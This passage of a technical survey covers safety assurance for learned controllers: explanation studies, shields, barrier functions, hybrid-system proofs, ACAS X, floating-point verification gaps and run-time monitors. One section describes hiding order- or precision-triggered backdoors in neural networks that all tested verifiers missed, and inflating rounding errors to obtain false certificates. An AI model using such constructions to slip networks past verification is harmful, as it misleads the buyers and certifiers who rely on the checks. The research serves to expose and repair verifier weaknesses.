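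They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Participants who weren't told about possible spurious signals couldn't detect the classifier's reliance on them with any of the explanations. Among those who were told, only one method helped, and only with visible signals. That method measures how much a classifier depends on a concept the user specifies, so the user must already suspect the right concept. Some heat-map methods also raised false alarms about classifiers that didn't rely on spurious signals.

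*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some post hoc explanations may be effective even for unknown signals. Both conclusions could be right if the explanations contain evidence of the problem but people overlook it. An assurance case that relies on a human reviewer still needs the reviewer to find that evidence.

### Helping physicians reject bad advice

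*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested whether explanations change what doctors prescribe. Each of 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 written cases. They had no help with some cases, and for the rest they saw either what other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with a simple feature-importance explanation.

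| Compared with no help | Change in fluid dose (mL per hour) | Change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Explaining the recommendation didn't measurably increase its influence on doctors. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were didn't predict how closely they followed the explained advice. Some commented that the inputs listed as important didn't seem physiologically plausible.

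This study measured influence and didn't compare safe advice with unsafe advice. An ideal explanation would make doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less, and the two effects could cancel out in an average. The study does cite an earlier experiment in which a psychiatric prescribing tool gave deliberately poor recommendations, and explanations didn't protect clinicians from those either.

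*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed gaze data from the 19 physicians in the simulated ward whose recordings were usable. The screen showed four explanations at once: similar training examples, the difference in expected return between doses, predicted mortality, and feature importance. If physicians used these explanations to detect bad advice, they should have looked at them more when the advice was unsafe.

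Physicians looked at the screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but almost all of the increase was in looks at the recommendation itself. Fixations (pauses of the gaze) on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice. This 25% difference was not statistically significant, but Nagendran and colleagues say they had too few participants to detect a difference. The result is therefore only weak evidence that physicians didn't turn to the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

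Physicians' ratings again did not match their behaviour well. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but the training examples only 1.4. Yet they looked at the training examples the most relative to their size, about six times as much as expected by chance.

Every physician in the experiment saw the explanations, so nobody knows how many unsafe doses the group would have stopped without them. The explanations and the advice were also both invented, so there was no real policy for the explanations to describe faithfully. A faithful explanation of a real fault, such as a dose based on a disconnected sensor, might have been more useful.

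### Investigating a failure

After an accident, engineers can load the recorded state into the same version of the policy and search for the smallest change to that state that would have made the policy act differently. This requires a complete log and an exact copy of the software. It also explains only the policy's part in the accident, and accidents often have other causes. Investigators of the Uber crash found the one-second braking delay and the discarded position history by examining the car's data and design, without needing to explain a neural network.

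There is little evidence on how well people investigate with such tools. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants tried to identify what triggered an agent's behaviour. Four of the five who watched automatically selected clips guessed the trigger after two videos, compared with two of the eight who used a tool for requesting specific clips. The tool was more useful for checking a guess. Five of its users identified the trigger at some point, and four of them could verify it. One participant objected that even 100 videos of the same behaviour wouldn't help, because the task was to refute a hypothesis.

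### Whether a safe policy has to be explainable

Rieder and colleagues assume that trust requires both safety guarantees and an understanding of how the system behaves. People who share this view can reply that the prescribing studies tested weak explanations. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* itself places feature importance at the lower end of what cognitive science counts as a comprehensive explanation. The reply is fair, but those who make it must then show that better explanations do improve decisions.

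Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explanations of opaque ones. The Pong example and the study by Adebayo and colleagues support this view, because post hoc explanations failed where a readable policy exposed the fault. The prescribing studies are not evidence against this view, since no physician in them saw a readable policy. But readable policies may not always be available. Delfosse and colleagues' policies matched or beat ordinary networks on nine games, but they received near-perfect object positions from the game's memory, and people helped choose their inputs and rewards. A controller for a taxiing aeroplane has to find the centre line in a camera image, and a readable steering rule doesn't make that step clearer.

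Others think good evidence about behaviour is enough. The philosopher Alex John London argued this for medicine, also in 2019, noting that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. The prescribing studies fit this view well. Doctors in the 2023 study rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and considered evidence from randomised trials more important to their use of an AI system than observational evidence.

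Behavioural evidence is the right final test, but it covers only the conditions someone thought to test. The Pong networks had excellent records until the opponent was hidden, and more ordinary games would not have revealed the failure. Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent because a readable tree gave them a reason to. The evidence against the networks was how they played in that modified game, which anyone could accept without trusting the tree.

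## Controllers that are correct by construction, and what the proof leaves open

Besides using tests and explanations to look for faults in an existing policy, engineers can derive a controller from the requirement so that it comes with a proof. Ravanbakhsh (2018), in *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design*, calls such controllers "correct by construction", because their design guarantees mathematically that the closed loop meets its specification. One such specification is that an artificial insulin system must always keep the patient's glucose between 70 and 200. The usual alternative is to design a controller, verify it, fix any fault found, and verify it again, but each fix can introduce a new fault.

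A proof can reduce the probability of a violation within the model to zero, but it doesn't change the probability that one of the six premises is false.

### A braking rule with a proof

A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate b stops after v²/(2b) metres. At 20 m/s with 8 m/s² of braking, that is 400/16 = 25 m. A controller that brakes fully no later than 25 m from a stationary obstacle is therefore provably safe at that speed.

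If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the same controller still starts to brake 25 m from the obstacle. The car then hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 25) = √200, or about 14 m/s, with half its kinetic energy left. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because its premise is that the car brakes at 8 m/s².

An engineer who expects wet roads can redo the proof with a deceleration of 4 m/s² and start braking at 50 m. If ice reduces the deceleration to 1 m/s², the car would need 200 m. The mathematics is sound for all three values, so someone has to find out from real roads and tyres which one to use.

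### Synthesis from temporal logic

In synthesis, a program takes a model and a requirement in temporal logic and searches for a controller that meets the requirement. Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, give the common example of a robot that must reach a goal and avoid bad regions, F Goal ∧ G ¬Bad. What the program can guarantee depends on the model:

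- In a deterministic model, each action has exactly one result, and the program returns a plan that meets the requirement.
- In a non-deterministic model, an action can have several results of unknown likelihood. The controller meets the requirement whichever of them occur.
- In a stochastic model, the results have probabilities, and the controller meets the requirement with probability at least 1 − ε.

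A deterministic model of the car would fix the braking rate at 8 m/s². A non-deterministic model could allow any rate from 4 to 8 m/s², and the resulting controller would be safe on both the dry road and the wet one.

If engineers synthesise the whole controller, they give up the advantages of training, such as learning to drive smoothly or save energy when nobody can write down exactly how to do it. The next two methods keep the learned policy and add a proved layer around it.

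### How to compute a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the method with a policy that learns to run a hot-water tank on little energy. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litres per second flow out. To limit wear, the valve has to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The shield's algorithm has five steps:

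1. Translate the requirement into an automaton, a machine that reads the sequence of observations and actions and enters an error state as soon as they break the requirement.
2. Write an abstraction of the surroundings as a second automaton. It can be coarse, but it must allow everything the real tank could do.
3. Combine the two into a game. In each round the environment picks an observation l and the controller then picks an action a. A game state g is a pair of automaton states, and δ(g, l, a) is the state that follows.
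4. Compute the winning region W. Start with all the states that aren't errors, and delete any state in which some observation would leave the controller with no action that stays in the set. Repeat until there is nothing more to delete.
5. In operation, allow action a in state g after observation l only if δ(g, l, a) is in W.

The tank's game has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres, so an alarm at 99 litres would come too late.

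Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, if the surroundings conform to the abstraction, the shielded policy never breaks the requirement and always has at least one permitted action. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the policy did next. Both results hold for a neural network of any size because the algorithm does not use the policy's internals.

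The construction counts any departure from the abstraction as a win for the controller. A worn valve that lets in 3 litres per second is such a departure, so the controller wins. But if that valve opens when the tank holds 93 litres, it could add 9 litres in three seconds, and the real tank would overflow.

### Barrier functions

A shield of this kind needs a finite list of states, whereas barrier functions work directly with continuous quantities such as distance and speed. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, consider systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change and u the control input. The engineer chooses a smooth function h that is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It is a control barrier function if in every state some available input u satisfies

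ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = kh for a positive constant k. Then h can't shrink faster than k times its own value, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−kt), which never falls below zero.

A system that starts in the safe set stays there under any Lipschitz continuous controller (one whose output never changes abruptly with the state) that always satisfies this inequality. This theorem also requires that the slope of h isn't zero on the set's boundary.

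For the car, let d be the distance to the obstacle and take h = d − v²/(2b), the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. If u is the acceleration, the inequality becomes u ≤ b(kh/v − 1). With b = 8 m/s², k = 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the limits are:

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 35 m | −1 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | −4 m/s² |
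| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² |

A safety filter changes the learned policy's requested input as little as possible to satisfy the inequality. At 45 m, the filter would raise a braking request of 1 m/s² to 4 m/s², but leave a request of 5 m/s² unchanged.

Ames and colleagues add that controllers of this kind drive the system back to the safe set if noise or modelling errors push it out. That requires the inequality to hold outside the set too, which it doesn't for this car. Once h is negative, full braking only keeps h constant, so the car hits the obstacle.

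Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that a filter can also be left with no input to choose when safety limits conflict with actuator limits. They derive conditions that rule this out for linear systems. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) examines filters that keep a system safe but make it settle somewhere unintended or circle indefinitely. For example, a delivery robot that gets stuck in front of a bollard still satisfies a requirement to avoid collisions.

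Finding h is difficult for complicated systems. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) trains one neural network as the controller and another as the barrier function. A logic solver searches for states that violate the barrier conditions, and training continues with any it finds. If the solver proves that there are none, the learned controller has a safety proof for the model of the system.

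### Proofs about hybrid systems

A car moves continuously, but its software makes decisions at intervals. A hybrid-system proof covers both. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, write the safety claim for an automated car as

init → [(env; aux; ctrl; plant)*] guarantee.

In words, if the initial conditions hold, the car is still behind the obstacle after any number of rounds. In each round, the environment places the obstacle (env), the driving software requests an acceleration (aux), a safety controller accepts or overrides it (ctrl), and the car moves for up to T seconds (plant). The driving software can be any program, including a neural network, that keeps its requests within certain limits, because the proof relies only on the safety controller.

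The engineer supplies a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start, stays true after every round, and implies the guarantee. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks all three properties.

The interval between decisions makes the braking rule stricter. A car that might accelerate at a rate a until the next decision needs a distance of at least

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

For T = 0.1 seconds and a = 2 m/s², the car in the example has to start braking at 27.5 m instead of 25 m.

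### How a prover can accept a faulty controller

In Selvaraj and colleagues' first faulty model, the controller's check leaves out the braking distance. It uses only the first two terms of the formula to test whether the car could reach the obstacle before the next decision. With the numbers above, the car would continue at 20 m/s until the obstacle was 2 m away and then hit it at about 19 m/s. KeYmaera X nevertheless proves that the car never passes the obstacle.

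The cause is an assumption about where obstacles can appear. No controller can avoid an obstacle that appears right in front of a moving car, so the model only allows obstacle positions that leave the car enough room to stop. But the obstacle's position is chosen afresh in every round. In the paper's example, a stationary car is 1 m from an obstacle and can brake at 3 m/s². It accelerates at 1.8 m/s² for one second, which leaves it 0.1 m from the obstacle and in need of 0.54 m to stop. The assumption then requires the obstacle to be at least 0.44 m further away in the next round. Reckless driving therefore counts as safe in this model, because the obstacle is moved whenever the car could not stop in time.

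In the second faulty model, the assumptions about the driving software are so strong that the car stays behind the obstacle whatever the safety controller does. An engineer can detect this error by deleting the safety controller and rerunning the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the original proof provided no evidence about the controller.

Selvaraj and colleagues prove a theorem to rule out each error. The first requires the loop invariant to be strong enough that the obstacle can always stay where it is, and the second requires at least one situation in which the car would break the invariant without the controller. Both faulty models fail these checks, and a corrected one passes. The checks are worth running, but they compare one part of the model with another, so they can't detect that the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones.

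### Requirements that nobody can formalise

The car's guarantee assumes the obstacle's position is known. A real car must work out from camera images whether a pedestrian is ahead, and nobody can write a formula over pixel values that is true of exactly the images that show a pedestrian.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of its perception component. For example, a requirement that a car keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves is easy to formalise and doesn't involve the neural network used for perception.

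This solves the problem of stating the requirement, but the proof still depends on how the network interprets pixels. To prove that the car keeps its distance, an engineer needs a premise about how far the detected positions can be from the true ones and how often the network misses an object. That premise has to come from tests, as TaxiNet's confusion matrices did.

### Assumptions about the environment

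Every proof of this kind relies on assumptions that limit what the surroundings can do. Suppose a pedestrian may step out from behind a parked van 2 m ahead of the car. Even with instant reactions and 8 m/s² of braking, the car can stop in time only if it is travelling at no more than √(2 × 8 × 2) = 5.7 m/s, about 20 km/h. If the engineer assumes instead that pedestrians never step out, the proof allows any speed but applies to very few streets.

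Seshia and colleagues doubt that there is a good compromise for city traffic. In rush hour it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. A model that allows every conceivable behaviour would produce so many unrealistic failures that engineers couldn't use it. The researchers suggest looking for the weakest assumptions that still guarantee the requirement and that the vehicle can monitor while driving.

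### What the sensors miss

The braking rule depends on the true distance and speed. If the distance reading can be wrong by up to 2 m, braking at a reading of 27 m makes the proof valid again. But a small margin doesn't help if the camera doesn't detect an obstacle until it is 15 m away, because the car then hits it at √(400 − 2 × 8 × 15), or nearly 13 m/s.

A shield that relies only on the policy's own perception has the same weakness. If TaxiNet estimates that a correctly placed aeroplane is pointing left, the shield would allow a right turn, since turning right would be correct if the estimate were true.

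In principle, synthesis can produce a controller that is safe in every state consistent with the observations so far. But the number of possible sets of consistent states can grow exponentially with the number of states. And if a car's sensor can miss an obstacle entirely, one could always be just ahead, so the only provably safe action is to stay parked. Engineers who want the car to move have to accept some probability of a missed obstacle, and they have to estimate that probability, which the proof seemed to make unnecessary.

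### Undecidability, scale and the doubt about driving

Seshia and colleagues note that even for linear hybrid systems, a fairly simple class, it is undecidable whether a system can reach a given state, meaning that no algorithm can answer this correctly in every case. Engineers can still prove particular systems safe, as with the braking car.

Decidable problems can still be too large to solve in practice. *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues, 2025) mentions that translating a safety requirement from temporal logic into an automaton can make the automaton double-exponentially larger than the formula. If a formula of length n needed 2^(2ⁿ) states, a formula of length 5 would need more than four billion. Most practical formulas need far fewer, but the automaton then has to be combined with a model of the physical system, which may itself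 be huge.

Seshia and colleagues expected correct-by-construction synthesis of AI systems to be "difficult, if not impossible" in many settings, such as autonomous driving, because of undecidability and the difficulty of modelling environments. They recommended combining design-time proofs with checks and recovery during operation.

Some technical obstacles have since become smaller. Edwards and colleagues show that a neural controller can have a proof, at least when equations describe its surroundings. Finkbeiner and colleagues address the problem that a synthesised controller normally works only for the system in its model. In their example, a scheduler assigns tasks to two processors. Ordinary synthesis would typically make it alternate between the two, which is correct only if each task takes exactly one time step. Their method instead attaches a condition to each action, such as that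 the first processor isn't busy. Engineers can then reuse the scheduler with another pair of processors after checking the conditions against a model of them.

Both advances still require a model of the physical system, and neither provides one for a city street seen through a camera. The doubt raised in 2017 therefore still seems right for a complete driving system. But Selvaraj and colleagues have shown that a proof is feasible for one component, such as an override that brakes for obstacles whose positions it is given.

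### ACAS X: an optimised table and its counterexamples

Engineers have used several of these methods on ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for all large aircraft. The systems instruct pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. They are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*).

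ACAS X's developers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process instead of writing the instructions as rules. They set a large penalty for a near mid-air collision and a small one for each alert, then used dynamic programming to compute a table of the expected score for every possible instruction in every state on a grid. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between grid points and, with some additional heuristics, picks the instruction with the highest score. The table comes from optimisation rather than trial-and-error training, but it shares a learned policy's main weakness, which is that a high average score doesn't guarantee safety in any particular encounter.

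Checking the table directly was infeasible because its 29,212,664 interpolation regions in five dimensions would give at least half a trillion cases. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) instead worked out the geometric configurations in which an instruction is safe, and proved the result in a hybrid-system model. The theorem, as restated in *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), is that the aircraft never collide if they start in a safe configuration and the system issues only instructions that are safe at the time.

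*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* compares the safe configurations with the advice of the actual system. Parts of the system's advice table were provably safe, but in some situations following its advice could lead to a near mid-air collision. Simulation could easily have missed these counterexamples if they are rare. The paper also extends the proof to sequences of instructions, which matters because a mild instruction can be acceptable if a stronger one follows in time.

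The theorem assumes that a pilot told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute responds within 5 seconds and then accelerates upward at a quarter of g or more. With the slowest response allowed, an aeroplane flying level at the same height as a level intruder gains 100 feet in just over 10.5 seconds. It is therefore safe if the instruction comes 11 seconds before the two are within 500 feet horizontally. But if the pilot takes 8 seconds to react, the aeroplane has gained only 36 feet by then.

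Pilots may also not follow the system's instructions. In 2002, two aircraft equipped with TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, collided over Überlingen, Germany. One crew followed its TCAS instruction to descend. The other crew also descended, on an air traffic controller's orders, despite a TCAS instruction to climb.

The earlier proofs also assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues removed that assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which both pilots choose their manoeuvres independently. Their proofs still assume a limit on how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, since no strategy can guarantee avoiding a more agile aircraft.

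The proofs are getting less labor-intensive. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original work took hundreds of hours of human interaction with KeYmaera X. The paper's own method derives an explicit description of the safe region automatically.

### ACAS Xu: compressing the table into neural networks

ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft, and it can also give instructions to turn. Its tables were too large for some avionics, so Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate them, which cut storage by a factor of about 1,000. These networks are research prototypes that became a standard test for verification tools. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex on 45 of them, each with 300 hidden units. They proved some of the desired properties and found inputs that violated others.

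Most of this work checked single decisions, such as whether a network raises an alert when an intruder is close and straight ahead. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters with an early set of the networks. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every instruction and an intruder that flies straight, yet still found encounters that end in a collision. Correct single decisions therefore don't guarantee a safe flight, and proofs about the original table don't apply to a network that only approximates it.

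### What simulation, pilots and flight tests still have to show

The proofs supplement conventional evidence from simulation. Developers run ACAS X on large numbers of simulated encounters drawn from statistical models of recorded air traffic. They measure the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A proof about safe configurations can't supply this ratio, because the ratio depends on how often each kind of encounter occurs.

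Studies with pilots have to measure how quickly crews respond and how often they ignore or contradict an instruction. Flight tests show whether the sensors, the data links between aircraft and the timing of the real equipment match the model. NASA and its partners flew an early version of ACAS Xu on Ikhana, a large unmanned aircraft, in 2014.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Seshia and colleagues, proposes applying the same approach to AI systems in general. Developers would supply a mathematical world model and a safety specification, and a verifier would produce an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model.

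The case for correct-by-construction controllers is strongest where a single failure would be catastrophic, because testing can't show that such a failure is rare enough. The AI that writes the controller and its proof needn't be trustworthy, since a small, well-understood program can check the proof. The world model can include probabilities and represent uncertainty, in which case the guarantee is a bound on the risk. People who disagree about the system's safety would also have explicit assumptions to argue about.

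Andrew Dickson objected in the same year that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has models of the human body or of society detailed enough to support guarantees about harm. This objection gets stronger as the AI gets more capable. The simple drone planner described earlier tended to favour actions whose chances of success its model overestimated. A powerful planner searching a world model for the best plan would be even better at finding where the model is too optimistic.

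Defenders of the proposal can point out that testing and monitoring also rest on assumptions, usually unwritten ones. Writing the assumptions down is worthwhile, but they may still be false. The proposal looks most promising for braking overrides, collision-avoidance systems and similar machines, where a few physical variables determine whether harm occurs. An AI that gives medical advice or writes software can do harm in ways that no existing model covers. Even for ACAS X, whose core table has only five dimensions, developers needed simulations, pilot studies and flight tests to justify the model.

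## Checking the running system: arithmetic, run-time monitors and updates

A proof or a flight test describes a controller as it was when engineers examined it. Two of the six premises concern the controller in service. One is that its software and hardware behave like the policy the analysts checked, and the other is that the safety argument stays true as the software and its surroundings change.

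### A sum that depends on its order

Most proofs about neural networks treat weights and outputs as exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, and they round after every operation. The common 32-bit format can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2²⁴) but not 16,777,217, which the computer rounds to 16,777,216. So:

- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
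- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

A neuron may add hundreds of weighted inputs, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and how many examples the program processes at once. The order affects how the sum is rounded, so two computers with identical weights can produce slightly different outputs. If two actions have almost equal scores, the computers may choose different actions.

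In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed early on that rounding can invalidate a proof. They used a verifier that should either prove that no small change to an image alters a network's answer, or find one that does. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just prove the answer stable, then searched for tiny changes that would alter the answer through rounding alone. They tried 64 images on each of five implementations of the same arithmetic and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, including 32 with one fast graphics-processor method and 8 with another. Because they had moved the images to the edge of what the verifier could prove, these rates are weak evidence about ordinary images.

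### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier is sound if everything it declares safe is safe. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier gives correct bounds on what the network would output in exact arithmetic. A practically sound one gives correct bounds on every output the network could produce on the hardware it runs on. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness, even for verifiers that account for rounding in their own calculations.

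To demonstrate the gap, they hid a small sum like the one above in a network that recognises handwritten digits. If the sum's result changes, the network gives wrong answers. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. Another, running on a graphics processor, was 0.11% accurate when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed ten at a time.

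The hardest version for verifiers adds 512 ones, then adds a large number (16,777,216 in 32-bit arithmetic) and subtracts it again. In that order, the result is exactly 512. But if the large number is added before the ones, rounding removes each of the ones and the result is 0. A verifier that computes the sum in the usual order has no rounding error to account for, so its bounds contain only 512.

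Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and all ten missed both the 512-ones backdoor and the one triggered by a change of precision. One objection to the first result is that none of the eight deployment environments they tried triggered the 512-ones backdoor. They reply that engineers can rarely list every order of operations a complicated system might use. The objection doesn't apply to the precision backdoor, which activates whenever someone verifies a network containing it in 64-bit arithmetic and runs it in 32-bit.

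### Certificates that allow for rounding

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) repairs one kind of robustness certificate. The original check uses the margin m, which is the gap between the score of the network's answer and that of a competing answer, and L, which is the most this gap can change per unit of change in the input. If m > Lε for every competing answer, then in exact arithmetic no input change of size ε or less can alter the network's answer.

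Murray found that a formally verified program that performs this check exactly can still issue false certificates. In one experiment, Murray added a million to every neuron in a network's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found a permitted change to the image that altered the network's answer.

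The repaired check requires m > Lε + E, where E bounds how far rounding could move the gap for any permitted input. The check rejected every false certificate Murray had found. On an ordinary digit network, the share of images both certified and correctly classified fell only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On colour photographs it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, but running the network more precisely tightened the bounds and raised the share to 27.52%.

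The repair assumes standard rounding and doesn't yet cover hardware-specific code or processors that merge several operations into one. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but nobody has verified the program that applies it. The certificate also covers only single classifications, so a controller would still need a closed-loop analysis.

### Why constructed failures count against a certificate

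Murray searched three ordinary networks for failures on certified test images, using changes of the usual size, and found none. A company that trained its own network could therefore reasonably consider rounding a smaller risk than, say, a dirty camera lens.

But a certificate is a claim about every input in a region, so one counterexample refutes it. The original check also gave nearly the same results for the ordinary network and the altered one. Its certificates therefore depended on an unstated assumption that rounding errors were small, which the supplier of the weights can make false. This matters to a company that relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept a controller it is buying.

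Engineers can check a controller more directly if it has few states. Gross's Markov chain for the blood bank has 5,209 states, so the hospital could run the installed program in every one and compare its platelet orders with those in the analysis. If all the orders match and the program always gives the same answer to the same input, rounding has not changed the chain. A controller that takes camera images has far too many possible inputs for this check.

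### Run-time assurance

A correctly installed policy can still meet a situation that the analysis left out. Run-time assurance adds protection that doesn't depend on the policy being right. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, it has four parts:

- an advanced controller, such as a learned policy, which performs well but which nobody has fully verified;
- a monitor, which checks the state of the system and sometimes the controller's next command;
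- a switching condition, which determines when the advanced controller loses control;
- a trusted fallback, which may perform worse but keeps the system safe.

The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, though neither controller is learned. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it runs a complex controller alongside a simpler one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the 747's limits.

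Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, distinguish filters, which make small corrections to a command without fully taking over control, from switches, which replace it with a planned manoeuvre. A latched switch keeps the fallback in control until specified conditions are met.

### Switching early enough, but not too often

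Suppose a learned agent is diving at 100 m/s towards an altitude floor. The fallback takes one second to respond and then pulls up with a net upward acceleration of 20 m/s². Before the aircraft levels out, it loses

100 × 1 + 100²/(2 × 20) = 350 m.

The monitor therefore has to switch at least 350 m above the floor. If it switches only when the aircraft reaches the floor, it will detect violations too late to prevent them. If it checks ten times a second, the aircraft can fall another 10 m between checks, or more if the agent steepens the dive.

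The recovery region is the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe, and the monitor should switch to the fallback before the system leaves it. Engineers can calculate this region in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains an alternative, in which the program simulates the fallback during operation and always keeps the most recent safe trajectory in reserve, so nobody has to prove the fallback safe beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that a design of this kind is safe and demonstrates it on simulated groups of F-16s whose neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

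A monitor can also switch too early. One that switches at 700 m keeps the agent out of 350 m of airspace that it could have used safely in this dive. With ten checks a second and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each, the fallback would take over unnecessarily about 36 times an hour. A delivery robot whose fallback is to stop might then stop in the middle of a road. Engineers are also tempted to weaken the protection when false alarms are frequent, as Uber did when it delayed its test car's emergency braking.

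In the traditional Simplex design, once the fallback takes over, it stays in control permanently, so a single false alarm can end the mission. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the neural network when it is safe, and retrains the network during operation to correct the behaviour that triggered the switch.

A monitor for physical safety also doesn't catch commands that are wrong in other ways, such as driving into a restricted zone. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) added a check on whether a learned controller's commands fitted its mission. In 36 simulated runs with deliberate faults, the check detected 89% of the faults and raised the mission success rate from 28% to 75%.

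### Checking that reality fits the model

The 350 m in the diving example is correct only if the aircraft can pull up at 20 m/s². ModelPlex derives a monitor for such assumptions from a proved model. At each step, the monitor checks whether the model allows the change from the previous measurements to the latest ones. The monitor comes with its own proof that the safety proof still applies when this check passes. If the check fails, the fallback takes over. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex to imprecise sensors and actuators.

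A run-time monitor can raise the alarm too late for the car to stop before an obstacle. At 20 m/s, the car is provably safe if it starts braking 25 m from the obstacle and decelerates at 8 m/s². After a tenth of a second, its speed should be 19.2 m/s. On a wet road that halves the braking, its speed is 19.6 m/s, and a monitor with accurate sensors raises the alarm. By then, the car is 23 m from the obstacle and needs 48 m to stop.

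Mitsch and Platzer's theorems reflect this difficulty. If the controller chooses a bad command, the fallback can replace it before it takes effect. But a departure from the modelled physics can be detected only from its effects, yet their recovery theorem for this case requires the fallback to intervene where the departure begins. Engineers could have the car gently test its brakes well before it needs them, or prove the controller safe for a range of braking rates.

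ModelPlex monitors are formulas in exact arithmetic, so rounding could undermine them too. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes the tool VeriPhy, which avoids this problem by generating machine code from a verified model and its monitors, and a proof that the code is correct.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

ModelPlex requires equations, which nobody has for what a camera should record on a city street. Engineers can instead use out-of-distribution detectors, which score how much an input, or a sequence of inputs and actions, differs from the training data. The detector raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

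*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares twelve detectors on four simulated control tasks. Each detector's score summarises the share of its alarms that are correct across all thresholds, and a perfect detector scores 1. The most consistent detector scored between 0.94 and 0.97. A simple statistical detector scored 0.91 on a four-legged robot but only 0.66 on a swinging two-part arm, so a detector's performance on one system is a poor guide to its performance on another.

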